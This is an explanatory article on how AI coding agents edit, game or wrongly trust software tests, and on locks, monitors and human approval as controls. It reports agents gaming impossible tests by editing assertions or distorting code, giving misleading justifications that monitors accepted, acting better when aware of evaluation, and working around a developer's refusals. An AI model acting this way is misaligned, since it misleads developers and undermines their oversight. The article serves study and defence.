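Chen and colleagues then gave Codex 27 hard cases, each from a commit that changed at least 100 Java files. GPT-5.4 had failed all of them on its own, even with the best context. Codex repaired 12 without the prepared context and 20 with it, a relative gain of 66.7%. The estimate is imprecise because there were so few cases, with a 95% confidence interval of 17% to 175%.

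Two of these cases show how an agent can damage a test without trying to game it. In the database Apache IoTDB, one class had become abstract, so programs could no longer create objects from it directly, and another class needed new inputs. Only the test's set-up code was out of date. Without the prepared context, Codex wrongly treated the program's behaviour as changed and rewrote the test's assertions, which check the results. With the context, Codex corrected the set-up code and left the assertions unchanged.

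The second case came from Pinpoint, a tool for monitoring applications. Codex first replaced the start-up procedure that the test exercised, and the test still failed. When given the prepared context, it kept the original procedure and supplied a missing file path. A reviewer who saw the first attempt in either case might have suspected gaming, but the agent had misunderstood the failure. Developers can make such mistakes less likely by giving the agent the failure message and the relevant code changes before it edits anything.

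### What a passing repair leaves unproved

Chen and colleagues counted a repair as successful if the test passed, but also looked for weakened assertions. They had GPT-5.4 compare each repair with the developer's version, and one of the researchers independently checked a random sample of about 380. The human and the model agreed on 98% of the sample, and fewer than 2% of the repairs they agreed on had weakened the test.

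This result is encouraging, but the conditions were favourable. Developers had already accepted the new code in every case, so there was no bug for a weakened test to hide. The comparison was also designed to catch obvious weakening, such as deleted assertions, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it may have missed subtler departures from the developer's intent.

Their study of the model DeepSeek-V3.2 gives a reason for caution. They recorded the steps in the reasoning it wrote before each repair. Only 45–58% of its passing repairs, depending on the context it received, included any analysis of what the original test was meant to verify. Written reasoning may omit some of what influences a model's answer, but the model evidently could often produce a passing test without discussing the second condition in their definition.

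Mutation testing partly checks whether a test can still detect bugs. A tool makes small changes to the program, such as replacing "75 or more" with "more than 75", and runs the test on each altered copy, called a mutant. A good test should fail on many mutants. The weakened `fee(60) >= 0` would pass on almost all of them. The stricter `fee(60) == 5` would still pass on a mutant that charged 5 euros on every order. Adding `fee(80) == 0` would catch that mutant, but only a test at exactly 75 euros would catch the change to "more than 75".

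Wang and colleagues applied this check to the updates that passed. The agents' tests caught 45–46% of the mutants and the developers' own tests of the same code caught 46–48%, so on this measure the agents' passing updates were almost as strong. However, the tool produced mutants for only about half of the tests, and it altered only lines that the commit had added or changed, so the comparison provides little evidence about how well the tests protect older behaviour.

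Agents can also use mutants while they work. *MuMuTestUp* (2026) describes a system that strengthens updated tests when they miss mutants. On 571 real updates, the system improved the mutation score by 16.66% over the best earlier method. But mutation testing has the same main weakness as the four runs, which is that it treats the new code as correct. If the new code sets the threshold to 85 when it should be 75, a tool might create a mutant with 75 and count the test `fee(80) == 5` as effective because it fails on that mutant, even though the mutant is the correct program.

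Chen and colleagues found that further rounds of repair produced more passing tests, but *Escaping the Self-Repair Trap* (2026) gives an example in which the quality of the assertions declined over successive rounds. After several failed attempts to satisfy a test, an agent may loosen the assertion because that is the easiest option left. A reviewer should therefore compare the final test with the original rather than with the agent's previous attempt.

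### When the agent says the test was wrong

Agents often explain a test edit by saying the test was wrong. In *AI Coding Agent Says the Test Was Wrong. Is It Right?*, Zilberfeld (2026) describes seeing the message "The test was wrong. Rewriting." seven times in a single build. Zilberfeld, who teaches software testing, had let the agent write both the program and its tests.

An agent's message that a test is wrong can be true. One of Zilberfeld's tests was supposed to recreate a race condition, a bug that appears only when two operations happen in a particular order. The test never ran the two operations at the same time, so it could not have found the bug. An agent that left the test unchanged would have given the developer false confidence.

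Zilberfeld objects that nobody can verify the agent's judgement from the message. Of the steps leading to the rewrite, Zilberfeld considers only the test run to be proof, because it gives a definite and repeatable result unless the test is flaky. The diagnosis that follows is hidden from the developer and might have been different on another day. Zilberfeld admits rarely reading the logs and having asked Claude to search them for tests it had called wrong. Zilberfeld describes accepting the results on that basis as "a bet" rather than trust.

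The post doesn't report how many of the seven rewrites were justified. The tests were also new, so the agent was revising its own work rather than a rule someone else had set. The same message deserves more suspicion when it concerns a test that has passed for years.

For an established test, the reviewer can start by running it on the old code. *Evaluating LLM-Based Test Generation Under Software Evolution* (2026) shows how informative this can be. In its experiment, language models wrote tests for programs whose behaviour had been deliberately changed. On the changed programs, 23,977 of the tests failed, but more than 99% of these passed on the original programs. The failing tests were well formed, but they described the original behaviour instead of the changed one.

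But this result doesn't show whether the new behaviour is right. A test that catches a bug in the new code also passes on the old code and fails on the new. A test that was wrong from the start can pass on old code that contains the same mistake, as `fee(50) == 5` did when the programmer wrote "more than 50". In that case the agent's claim would be correct, but the reviewer would need the shop's original rule to confirm it.

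An agent can make the opposite mistake and change the code when the test is obsolete. Maddila and colleagues found that engineers at Meta often complained that their repair agent undid the change that had caused a test to fail, or altered the program in some other way, when it should have updated the test. In the shop example, the agent would change the threshold back to 50 euros so that `fee(60) == 0` passed.

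They responded by adding a check that flagged fixes resembling a reversal of the original change, and experimented with letting the agent edit some tests. They also concluded that there was no way to know in advance whether a failure required changing the code or the test.

### Evidence a reviewer can ask for

The reviewer first needs a statement of the changed requirement that the agent didn't write. For the shop, this might be a message from the sales manager saying that free shipping now starts at 75 euros. A summary by the agent isn't enough, because an agent that misread 75 as 85 may repeat the error in the code, the test and the summary. If the agent claims that the test was always wrong, the reviewer needs the requirement that applied when the test was written. For a renamed function, the developer's instruction to rename it is enough.

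*LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026) similarly suggests linking each assertion in a model-written test to its source, such as a clause in the requirements or an example that someone has validated. The paper treats the benefit of these links as an open research question and warns that a plausible explanation without a verified link doesn't establish that benefit. The link is useful only if the reviewer, or a reliable tool, checks that the source supports the expected value.

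The reviewer also needs to know what behaviour the old test protected and which test protects it now. `fee(60) == 0` would have caught a bug that charged customers who qualified for free shipping. After the threshold rises, `fee(60) == 5` can't catch that bug, but `fee(80) == 0` can. If no remaining test protects the old behaviour, the agent should explain why the shop no longer needs it, for instance because free shipping has ended.

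Finally, the reviewer should see the old and new assertions side by side. *The Verification Horizon* lists signs of tampering, such as changed expected outputs, but these don't prove gaming by themselves. The honest update also changes an expected output, from 0 to 5, and only the requirement justifies that change.

Counting assertions is a poor substitute for reading them. Milanese and colleagues found that among accepted pull requests that modified tests, those involving agents had 31% higher odds of adding assertions. This is some evidence that agents don't routinely empty tests, although projects may have rejected worse changes. But more assertions don't always make a test stronger. An agent could replace `fee(60) == 0` with `fee(60) >= 0` and `fee(60) <= 5`, which would accept both the old price and the new one.

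Some edits can require more evidence than others. For a rename, the reviewer can confirm at a glance or with a script that only the name has changed. A new expected value takes more care because someone has to connect it to a decision about the product. If nobody can find a decision about what a 60-euro order should cost to ship, the reviewer should keep the old assertion and ask the person responsible for the price.

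## What a lock prevents, and what happens when the locked test is wrong

Reviewing test edits this carefully takes time, and many developers would rather forbid them. A lock stops an agent from changing the test file, but the agent can still game the test by changing the program, and the lock also protects tests that are wrong. The most detailed evidence on both problems comes from ImpossibleBench, an October 2025 experiment by Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini in which every altered test contradicted the task. Newer models have replaced the ones it covered, so its rates are out of date, but its design is still useful because each task gives an agent a wrong test that it isn't allowed to change.

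### An experiment built on wrong tests

The tasks came from two existing benchmarks. LiveCodeBench has short, difficult problems that a single function can solve. SWE-bench has real bugs from open-source Python projects, where a fix may involve several files. Zhong and colleagues had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4, alter the tests in two ways. A "one-off" alteration changes one expected value, such as replacing `fee(60) == 0` with `fee(60) == 1`. A "conflicting" alteration keeps the original assertion and adds one that contradicts it, so passing the suite would require both results at once.

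ImpossibleBench checked its SWE-bench alterations by running each altered test on the project's real fix and on the unfixed code, and dropped the task if either passed. That left 349 tasks in each version. It skipped this check for the 103 LiveCodeBench problems because they had no standard solutions.

The study tested four models from OpenAI (GPT-5, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini), three from Anthropic (Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.1) and the open model Qwen3-Coder. On SWE-bench, the agents could read and edit the test files, but they were instructed not to edit them and to stop if a test contradicted the description. Each agent could submit up to ten times and saw which tests had failed after each submission. The gaming rate is the share of tasks passed, so the ideal score is zero.

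In the summary chart, GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks, Claude Sonnet 3.7 70%, Claude Opus 4.1 54%, Claude Sonnet 4 48% and o3 39%. On the conflicting tasks, GPT-5 passed 54%, Claude Opus 4.1 50% and o3 49%. Models gamed the tests far less on the short problems, where GPT-5 passed only 2.9% of the one-off version.

Unexpectedly, the easier a SWE-bench task was in its original form, the more often agents gamed the altered version, possibly because even a shortcut takes time to find in a complicated codebase. Averaged over the models, allowing several submissions with feedback raised success on the unaltered tasks from 80% to 83% and gaming on the altered ones from 33% to 38%.

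The SWE-bench rates need some caution because some of the passes in 2025 may have come from agents that repaired a broken test file. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), which reused the benchmark, left out 54 of 348 one-off tasks and 66 of 348 conflicting ones because the alteration had broken the test file, for instance by stopping it from compiling. The original check could not have caught this, since a broken file fails on every program.

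The rates also combine acts that would matter very differently to a developer. In one task from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, Claude Sonnet 3.7 fixed the bug correctly and confirmed the fix with a separate script. It then ran into a test assertion that had been altered to require a class and its copy to be different objects. The agent found, and confirmed, that Python returns the same class in this situation. Its instructions told it to stop at this point, but it reversed the assertion and reported the edit in its closing summary.

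The agent disobeyed a clear order, but its program was correct and its edited test was essentially correct too. Another agent might leave the tests alone, as ordered, but make `fee` return 1 for an order of exactly 60 euros, so that a customer pays the wrong price. The benchmark counts both as violations, which is right if it is meant to measure whether agents follow instructions. A lock prevents only the test edit, which did less harm here.

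### Read-only and hidden tests

Zhong and colleagues repeated the SWE-bench experiment with read-only tests and again with hidden tests. Before scoring in the read-only condition, they restored any test the agent had changed. Agents did as well on the ordinary tasks as they had with full access, and editing a test no longer helped them pass an impossible task.

How much this reduced gaming depended on the model's habits. On the conflicting tasks, the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder had edited the tests in more than 79% of the cases where they gamed them, and the lock was particularly effective against Claude Opus 4.1. GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods. On the one-off tasks, the OpenAI models mostly left the test file alone and tailored the program to the test, which a lock allows. (Another AI model sorted the cases by method, so the shares are approximate.)

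Hiding the tests cut gaming to nearly zero. Most of the few remaining passes seem to have come from programs written broadly enough to accommodate unexpected tests. But the agents also solved fewer ordinary tasks. Tests often contain details that a written description omits, such as the name of a function or the order of its inputs. An agent that can't see `shipping_fee(60, "home") == 0` might put the country first and fail the test even though it calculates every fee correctly.

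Zhong and colleagues recommend hiding the tests or making them read-only during implementation. For everyday work, read-only tests look like the better default because the agent can still read the information it needs. A developer can also keep a second, hidden set for a final check.

The value of that second set probably depends on program size. In *SpecBench*, a benchmark of long programming tasks, every leading agent passed nearly all the visible tests but did worse on hidden ones. The gap grew by 28 percentage points with each tenfold increase in code size. In the most blatant case, a "compiler" was a 2,900-line lookup table of memorised test inputs. A read-only suite would not have prevented this, because the table leaves the tests untouched. Part of the gap must come from ordinary bugs, though, because an agent can fail a hidden test without gaming the visible ones.

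Hidden tests seem to matter less on short problems. *EvilGenie* (Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared ways of detecting gaming on problems from LiveCodeBench. An AI judge that assessed the agents' solutions was highly effective in clear cases, and hidden tests improved detection only minimally.

### Instructions, flags and monitors

Developers can also try to change how the agent responds to a bad test. Zhong and colleagues compared four prompts on the conflicting LiveCodeBench problems, all of which forbade editing the tests. The loosest instructed the model to follow the specification and pass all the tests, two instructions that contradict each other when the task is impossible. The strictest instructed it to evaluate the tests critically, stop if one was flawed, explain the flaw, and not shape the code to fit the test.

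The models in this experiment had no tools for editing files. They received the tests in the prompt and sent back code, which is close to working under a lock. GPT-5 still gamed up to 92% of the tasks with looser prompts, compared with 1% with the strictest. The wording of the prompt did not significantly affect performance on the original problems.

The gain was much smaller on SWE-bench, where the main results already used a strict prompt. On that benchmark, the researchers also tried letting the agent submit a fixed phrase asking for human intervention if it found an error in the task. Submitting the phrase ended the run immediately.

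| Change | Tasks | GPT-5 | o3 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looser prompt to strictest | Conflicting, LiveCodeBench | 92% to 1% | Above 85% to 33% | Not stated |
| Looser prompt to strict | Conflicting, SWE-bench | 66% to 54% | Not stated | 55% to 50% |
| Adding the option to flag | Conflicting, SWE-bench | 54% to 9% | 49% to 12% | Much smaller effect |

The flag slightly lowered performance on the ordinary tasks. That looks like a good tradeoff for the two OpenAI models, but the benefit was small for Claude Opus 4.1, and a read-only suite would have helped more.

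Prompts have had weaker effects elsewhere. *BAITBENCH* (2026) gave seven agents machine-learning tasks with planted optional shortcuts, such as test data that overlapped with the training data. Adding a rule about valid solutions reduced gaming by only about 6 percentage points, from a rate above 50%, and DeepSeek V4 Pro gamed 8 points more often with the rule. Exploiting leaked data is different from satisfying a wrong test, so this doesn't contradict the GPT-5 result, but it suggests that developers should measure an instruction's effect before relying on it.

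A third option is to let the agent work and have another model read the record afterwards. Zhong and colleagues tried Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 as monitors. When an agent had passed an impossible task, the monitors caught the gaming 86–89% of the time on LiveCodeBench but only 42–65% of the time on SWE-bench. The monitors also flagged some successful runs on the original tasks, and most of the flagged runs the researchers read turned out to be gaming too.

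One of the missed cases involved Django's connection to the MySQL database. The task was to replace two outdated setting names, `db` and `passwd`, with `database` and `password`. Claude Opus 4.1 first wrote code that gave the new name `database` precedence, as the task required. The altered test required the old name to take precedence, so the agent reversed the order and justified this as backward compatibility. The monitor accepted the explanation because the code did support both names. The record doesn't show whether the agent invented an excuse or misunderstood the task. Either way, the code contradicted the request and passed the test.

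Later tools may make this kind of review easier. *Hodoscope* (2026) compared about 7,000 actions by GPT-5 on the original SWE-bench tasks with about 26,000 on the impossible ones, and looked for groups of actions that appeared only on the impossible tasks. It automatically found several forms of gaming, including edited assertions and special cases in the code, that Zhong and colleagues had identified by reading whole transcripts. A team using this method would have to collect a set of ordinary runs for comparison.

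### Results from newer models

Anthropic has since run its own tests with impossible coding problems. According to *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Claude Mythos Preview's system card (the safety report published with a model), that model gamed 37.5% of the problems with no special instruction and 20% when told not to. For the older Claude Opus 4.6, the rates were 45% and 37.5%, so the instruction reduced gaming much more in the newer model. The problems may differ from those in ImpossibleBench, so these rates aren't directly comparable with the 2025 ones.

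Later reports mostly show further improvement in the leading models. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes the model as less likely than its predecessors to ignore explicit constraints or falsely claim to have finished a task. *Coding or Cheating?*, which ran eight models on twenty coding tasks, concluded that recent Claude models no longer showed the gaming that users had reported. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, covers a December report that found the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

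*CheatBench* (2026), which covers ten kinds of work including software engineering, found in September, however, that leading models still had a strong tendency to cheat. On ImpossibleBench tasks in *Breaking Bad* (2026), models including versions of Qwen and Gemma often deleted the failing test or wrote its expected answer into the code, despite explicit instructions. A team that uses one of these models has more reason to lock its tests than a team using the latest Claude.

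Low rates on a benchmark may also overstate how well a model behaves in ordinary use, because the model may behave better when it knows it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.2 took planted shortcuts in about 10% of runs, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5. When peralice added a line to one task saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, Fable 5.2's rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the earlier Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

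### When a lock preserves a bug

A lock can also make a bug harder to fix if the locked test expects the faulty behaviour. The planted-fault experiment by Charoosaei and colleagues shows how such tests get into a suite and how long they stay there.

Part of the cause is how the tools choose which tests to keep. A typical test generator runs each new test on the current code and accepts only those that pass. If the code has a bug, the tool rewrites or discards tests that expose it and keeps tests that assert the buggy behavior. Charoosaei and colleagues kept tests that still failed after the last round of revision, and found that some had failed because of a real bug.

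In one example from SciPy, a scientific computing library, the planted bug reversed a check for a missing component, so an ordinary call to the function raised an error. The generated test asserted that this call should raise an error. Between 37% and 57% of the fault-enforcing tests expected an error, compared with 3–9% of the tests that revealed a fault. A reviewer should look closely at any new test that expects an ordinary request to fail.

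Later code changes seldom fix such tests. Charoosaei and colleagues put each bug back into the code after each of up to 49 later changes they sampled, and reran the test. Most of the tests still passed with the bug present at the end. Nearly all the others had dropped out because developers had rewritten the faulty code, and almost none had begun to detect the bug. The projects' own tests eventually failed on the bug in 36% of the SciPy cases, but in only 6% of the Qiskit cases and 8% of the pandas cases. When the researchers let bugs build up in one codebase, with as many as 24 present at once, 83–92% of the bugs still had a test enforcing them at the end.

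Such a test causes trouble when somebody fixes the bug, because the corrected code fails and a developer has to work out whether the fix or the test is wrong. If an agent is doing the work and the test is locked, the easiest way to make the suite pass again is to undo the correct fix. In the shop, a locked `fee(50) == 5` would push an agent back towards "more than 50" each time it tried to implement "50 or more".

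Charoosaei and colleagues didn't study locks or ask agents to fix the planted bugs, so nobody knows how often this happens. The bugs were simple, automatically generated changes, the tests came from a single small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and the experiment assumed that no developer checked the tests. A team that reviews its tests should do better. The experiment also included only bugs that a model could detect with a test, so the share of revealing tests may be lower in practice.

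Someone should therefore check the expected values before locking a test. Charoosaei and colleagues advise comparing them with the specification or the change description, not the current code's output. Giving a model the specification also helps, but *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) concludes that tests written this way still miss too many faults to be reliable, and that a person has to validate the expected results. Locking a suite that an agent generated and nobody read protects it against gaming, but may also preserve the agent's mistakes.

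### What an agent can do about a wrong locked test

Suppose a developer asks an agent to raise the free-shipping threshold from 50 to 75 euros and forgets that the test `fee(60) == 0` is locked. The agent cannot honestly satisfy both the request and the test.

The agent can change `fee` as requested, leave the test failing, and explain the conflict. The program is then correct, and the developer knows what to do next. But the suite still fails, so no automatic check can distinguish this from an unfinished job. A script that keeps the agent running until the tests pass will send it back to work, even though it has nothing legitimate left to do.

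The agent can also leave the threshold at 50 euros. The suite passes, but the shop doesn't get its new rule. This does little harm if the agent reports that it made no change, but more if it says the task is complete.

Or it can distort the program to fit the test, for example by charging 5 euros on every order below 75 except one of exactly 60. The tests pass and most prices are right, so a developer who looks only at the test results has no reason to suspect an error, and customers will find it first. The Django agent did much the same when it gave the outdated name priority. A distorted program is usually worse than an unauthorised test edit, because the edit appears in the list of changed test files.

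An agent working with locked tests therefore needs a permitted way to object. The flag experiment shows why an instruction in the prompt may not be enough. The strict SWE-bench prompt told GPT-5 to stop if it found a flawed test, but GPT-5 still gamed 54% of the conflicting tasks. The software around the model didn't let it stop, and kept returning the failed tests and asking for another attempt until the allowed turns ran out. Once the agent could end the run by raising a flag, the gaming rate fell to 9%.

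Some evidence from models' internal activity suggests that repeated failure contributes to gaming. *Breaking Bad* tracked a pattern of internal activity associated with a task going badly. In 85% of the transcripts with cheating, the pattern was stronger in the three turns before the cheating than it had been ten to twenty turns earlier. The rise distinguished cheating runs from honest ones only moderately well, so it can't reliably warn of cheating. Still, an agent can't honestly pass a locked test that is wrong, so it keeps failing, and an early exit would limit those failures.

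To object usefully, an agent should name the test and the requirement that the test contradicts, and leave its best honest version of the program in place. The run should then end with a status separate from success and failure, so that a person can decide whether to unlock the test. An agent may also blame a correct test for a bug it can't find, and the small loss of performance on ordinary tasks suggests that some agents gave up on problems they could have solved. A false objection takes the developer a few minutes to read. If the agent instead distorts the program to pass the test, the error may go unnoticed until a customer complains about a shipping charge.

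## Test edits that a human approves

When an agent reports a conflict with a locked test, someone has to decide whether to change the test or the code. In the simplest workflow, the agent writes the test edit, which takes effect only after a person approves it.

### From a failing test to an approved edit

Approval protects the tests only if the approver notices the test edit. Slim, in *Your AI coding agent is gaslighting you*, describes asking Claude Code to add pagination to a web service so that it would return the list of users one page at a time. The tests passed and Slim approved the commit. Two days later a colleague asked why the list contained all 50,000 users. Claude had changed the expected page size in an existing test from 20 to 50,000, and the commit Slim approved included that change.

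Slim now has the agent stop whenever an existing test fails and report which test it was, what behaviour it protected and which of the agent's own changes broke it. If the agent also has to cite a requirement, the report can start a full procedure:

1. A locked test fails, and the lock stops the agent from editing it.
2. The agent stops and reports the failing test, the behaviour it protected, the change that broke it and the requirement that justifies an edit.
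3. The agent proposes the edit as a diff (a line-by-line comparison of the old and new text) without applying it.
4. A person approves the edit, rejects it or corrects the requirement.
5. A script applies the approved diff and commits it separately from any code change.
6. The lock closes and the agent resumes coding.

Phoenix's *Edit-Locking Hand-Crafted Logic with Agent Hooks* describes a lock that could support this procedure. Phoenix built it to protect finished functions, such as pricing code, but it would work for test files too. Before Claude Code edits a file, it runs a script that looks for a lock marker. If the script finds one, it blocks the edit and sends the agent a message. Phoenix recommends that the message explain what is locked and why, and tell the agent to propose a diff and stop. Without an explanation, the agent may avoid the file.

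A second script on the build server compares a digital fingerprint of each locked section with a stored value, which catches edits made outside Claude Code. To change a locked section, a developer edits the text, updates the fingerprint and labels the commit "unlock" so reviewers can see the change was deliberate.

In the fifth step, applying the exact diff is safer than giving the agent temporary write access, because the agent could make other edits while it had access. The script should also get the approval from the review tool, not from the agent, which may report an approval it never received.

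### The same edit, approved and rejected

In the shop, an agent could propose changing `fee(60) == 0` to `fee(60) == 5` during two quite different tasks.

| Part of the request | Task: raise the threshold to 75 euros | Task: move the threshold to the settings file |
|---|---|---|
| Failing test | `fee(60) == 0` | `fee(60) == 0` |
| Behaviour it protected | Orders above the threshold ship free | Orders above the threshold ship free |
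| Change that broke it | The threshold rose from 50 to 75 euros | `fee` now reads the threshold from the settings |
| Requirement | The sales manager's message: free shipping starts at 75 euros | None |
| Proposed edit | `fee(60) == 5`, plus `fee(80) == 0` | `fee(60) == 5` |
| Decision | Approve | Reject |

When the threshold rises, the developer confirms the figure in the manager's message. Both assertions follow from the new rule, so the developer approves the edit, and the script commits it with a link to the message. If the agent had misread the figure as 85, the developer would have corrected the requirement, and the agent would have had to redo the code and the proposed test.

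Now suppose the agent stored the threshold as 5,000 cents when it moved it to the settings file, but `fee` still compares it with an order value in euros. Almost every customer now pays for shipping. The developer can reject the request without finding this bug, because prices weren't supposed to change and the agent has cited no requirement for a new price.

A rejection should include a reason. According to Anthropic's documentation, a developer who refuses an action in Claude Code can add a comment, and the agent receives it as the reason and continues working. Without a comment, the agent normally stops.

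The comment should also rule out obvious ways around the refusal. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners about how they handle agents' requests. After one of them refused several requests from Codex during a debugging session, the agent stopped asking and carried on by another route, and the developer couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the refusals. Salerno and colleagues recommend that tools let users distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. In the shop, "don't edit this test" would leave the agent free to add a special case for 60-euro orders. A comment such as "Orders of 50 euros or more still ship free, so fix the calculation for all of them" would rule that out.

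### Where approval can happen

A team can have a human approve test edits during the agent's session, in a separate commit or pull request, or when the work is merged into the main version of the project.

| Point of approval | What the approver sees | How long the agent waits | What can slip through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt during the session | One edit, usually as a diff | Seconds if the developer is watching, otherwise until they return | Edits made by a script; edits approved out of habit |
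| Separate test-only commit or pull request | All the test edits together, with reasons | Often hours | Mistakes that a second person might have caught |
| Required review by the test folder's owners | The whole pull request | Hours or longer | Changes to test data or settings outside the folder |

A developer may have to turn on the prompt for approving edits. Anthropic's *Permission modes* explains that interactive Claude Code sessions now start in auto mode, in which a second model, called the classifier, reviews risky actions in place of the user. But Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says that edits to files inside the project skip the classifier because developers can review them later in version control, so by default an agent can edit a test without anyone approving it first.

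To get an approval prompt, the developer can add an "ask" rule for the test folder, which still applies in auto mode. A "deny" rule gives stronger protection, but it overrides every "allow" rule, so the developer has to remove or narrow it before the agent can make even one approved edit.

Prompts also vary in how much they reveal. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that diffs and plans give the approver the most information, while most prompts in commercial tools show only a one-line command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains. If that code rewrites a test, the developer won't see the change in the prompt, but a fingerprint check would catch it afterwards.

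Nobody can answer a prompt during an unattended run, so Claude Code denies any action that needs approval unless the developer has set up a rule or script to decide. An agent working overnight should therefore save its request and continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer.

Putting the test edit in a separate commit gives the reviewer more context and lets them compare the old and new tests on both versions of the code. The updated assertion `fee(60) == 5` fails on the old code, so merging it alone would break the main suite. The team can keep the test edit as its own commit but merge it with the code change.

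The wait for human review can be long. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from agents. The median time from opening a pull request to its review rose from 3.9 hours in each reviewer's earlier period to 13.5 hours in the later one.

A separate pull request doesn't guarantee a second reader either. Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* (2026) covers Raida and Hou's study of 25,264 pull requests by agents. In 78.9% of them, a single developer reviewed the agent's code, made any corrections and merged it.

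Teams that want a particular person to decide can name owners for the test folder. GitHub's *About code owners* describes how to do this. A line such as `/tests/ @shop/test-team` in a file called CODEOWNERS makes GitHub ask the shop's test team for a review whenever a pull request changes the folder. An administrator can also require an owner's approval before the change is merged. If the line names several owners, approval from any one of them is enough. GitHub doesn't automatically request reviews of drafts, so if an agent leaves its work as a draft, the owners may not know it needs their review.

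If several lines in the CODEOWNERS file match a file, only the last one applies, so a later line giving all Python files to another team would take the Python tests away from the test team. GitHub also skips any line it can't parse. The CODEOWNERS file itself needs an owner, or someone could change the assignments without the test team's approval. But an agent can't remove the owners in the same pull request that edits the tests, because GitHub uses the version of the file on the branch that will receive the changes.

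A project can require review for only some test changes, so that the owners aren't involved every time. GitLab's *AI-Assisted Development Playbook* recommends a build job that fails if the number of tests falls, unless someone has added a label allowing it. Deleting an obsolete test then becomes an explicit exception. The job wouldn't have caught Slim's pagination edit, which left the number of tests unchanged.

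### How much to put in one request

The agent can ask a human to approve edits test by test, file by file or by requirement change. Asking about each test produces the most requests and makes it harder to see what the edits have in common. When the shop raises its threshold, the tests for orders of 49, 50 and 60 euros all need attention for the same reason. Grouping by file doesn't help much, because one file may contain a renamed function, a new price and an unrelated correction.

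One request per requirement usually works best. The developer reads the new shipping rule once, then checks each old and new assertion against it. An edit that doesn't follow from the rule is easy to spot, and the developer can reject it alone. If a large change affects dozens of tests in different ways, the agent can split the request by kind of edit.

Figures from Claude Code give some support for asking for approval less often, with each request covering more of the work. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. The gap shows that people are willing to refuse when a request describes the work and not just the next command. It doesn't prove that they read plans more carefully, because a plan also leaves more room for disagreement.

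Renaming a function can affect more tests than a developer wants to read. If `fee` becomes `shipping_fee` in 200 tests, the agent can ask the developer to approve one rule, which is to replace the old name with the new one in the listed files and change nothing else. A script then applies the rule to the original files and compares the result with the agent's version. If they are identical, the agent has not changed any expected values or removed any assertions. If 197 tests match, the developer only has to read the other three.

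The script should compare the complete text, not just the expected values. Otherwise it would accept the weakened assertion `shipping_fee(60) >= 0`, which still has the expected value 0. It should also replace only whole names, or a variable called `coffee` will become `cofshipping_fee`.

The same method can handle an added input. If most tests need the delivery country `"home"`, the rule can include that value. Tests that need another country become exceptions for the developer to read.

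Rules that cover edits nobody has seen yet are riskier. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested standing rules with 113 people who had no professional software background. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Some participants approved each action separately, while others first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something.

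The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but the share of overreach that participants blocked was 20 percentage points lower with rules. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions themselves during the day. Participants personally approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead.

These were everyday tasks such as email and purchases, so the percentages don't carry over to programming. But Yan's result is a reason to avoid a standing rule such as "the agent may update tests when an interface changes", which leaves the agent or a tired developer to decide which edits qualify. Permission to replace one function name in 200 listed tests leaves almost nothing to interpret, and a script can check the edits.

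### Whether people read what they approve

Developers accept nearly every permission prompt. Anthropic put the share at 93% when it introduced auto mode and at 97% in August 2026. Most prompts concern safe, routine commands, so the high rate doesn't prove that developers are careless. To find out whether people notice a bad request, Anthropic had an outside firm recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command.

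Only 13.6% of the testers refused the command. About 17% refused early in a session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more prompts. The auto-mode classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers had less to lose because they weren't working on their own projects, and Anthropic used the results to justify making auto mode the default. Even so, the decline within sessions is strong evidence of approval fatigue, the loss of attention that comes with approving many routine requests.

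Developers' own accounts are more favourable, but many also say they don't read requests carefully. Of the 107 practitioners who answered the permission questions in a survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee, describing work with a deadline three hours away, said, "I'm not going to read anything."

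About 77% of the respondents said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% said the same about requests they didn't expect. A request to change a locked test should therefore get more attention than a routine command, as long as such requests stay unusual.

Studies of pull requests have produced conflicting evidence on whether agents are making reviewers more lenient. Yu and colleagues found that the 400 reviewers in their study approved 30.1% of agents' work in their earlier reviews and 36.8% in their later ones. The average number of comments on specific lines fell by 22% between the reviewers' first tenth of reviews and their last. Over the same months, approval of human pull requests in the same repositories fell. This pattern fits approval fatigue, but the agents' code may also have improved, and Yu and colleagues did not measure its quality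 directly.

Awan (2026) reached a different conclusion in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, published at the software engineering conference ESEM. The study followed 669 developers in 103 repositories before and after they adopted agents. Their reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive, but so did those of 228 developers in repositories with no agent activity. Awan therefore attributes the change to wider trends in software development. Testing discipline improved slightly after developers adopted agents.

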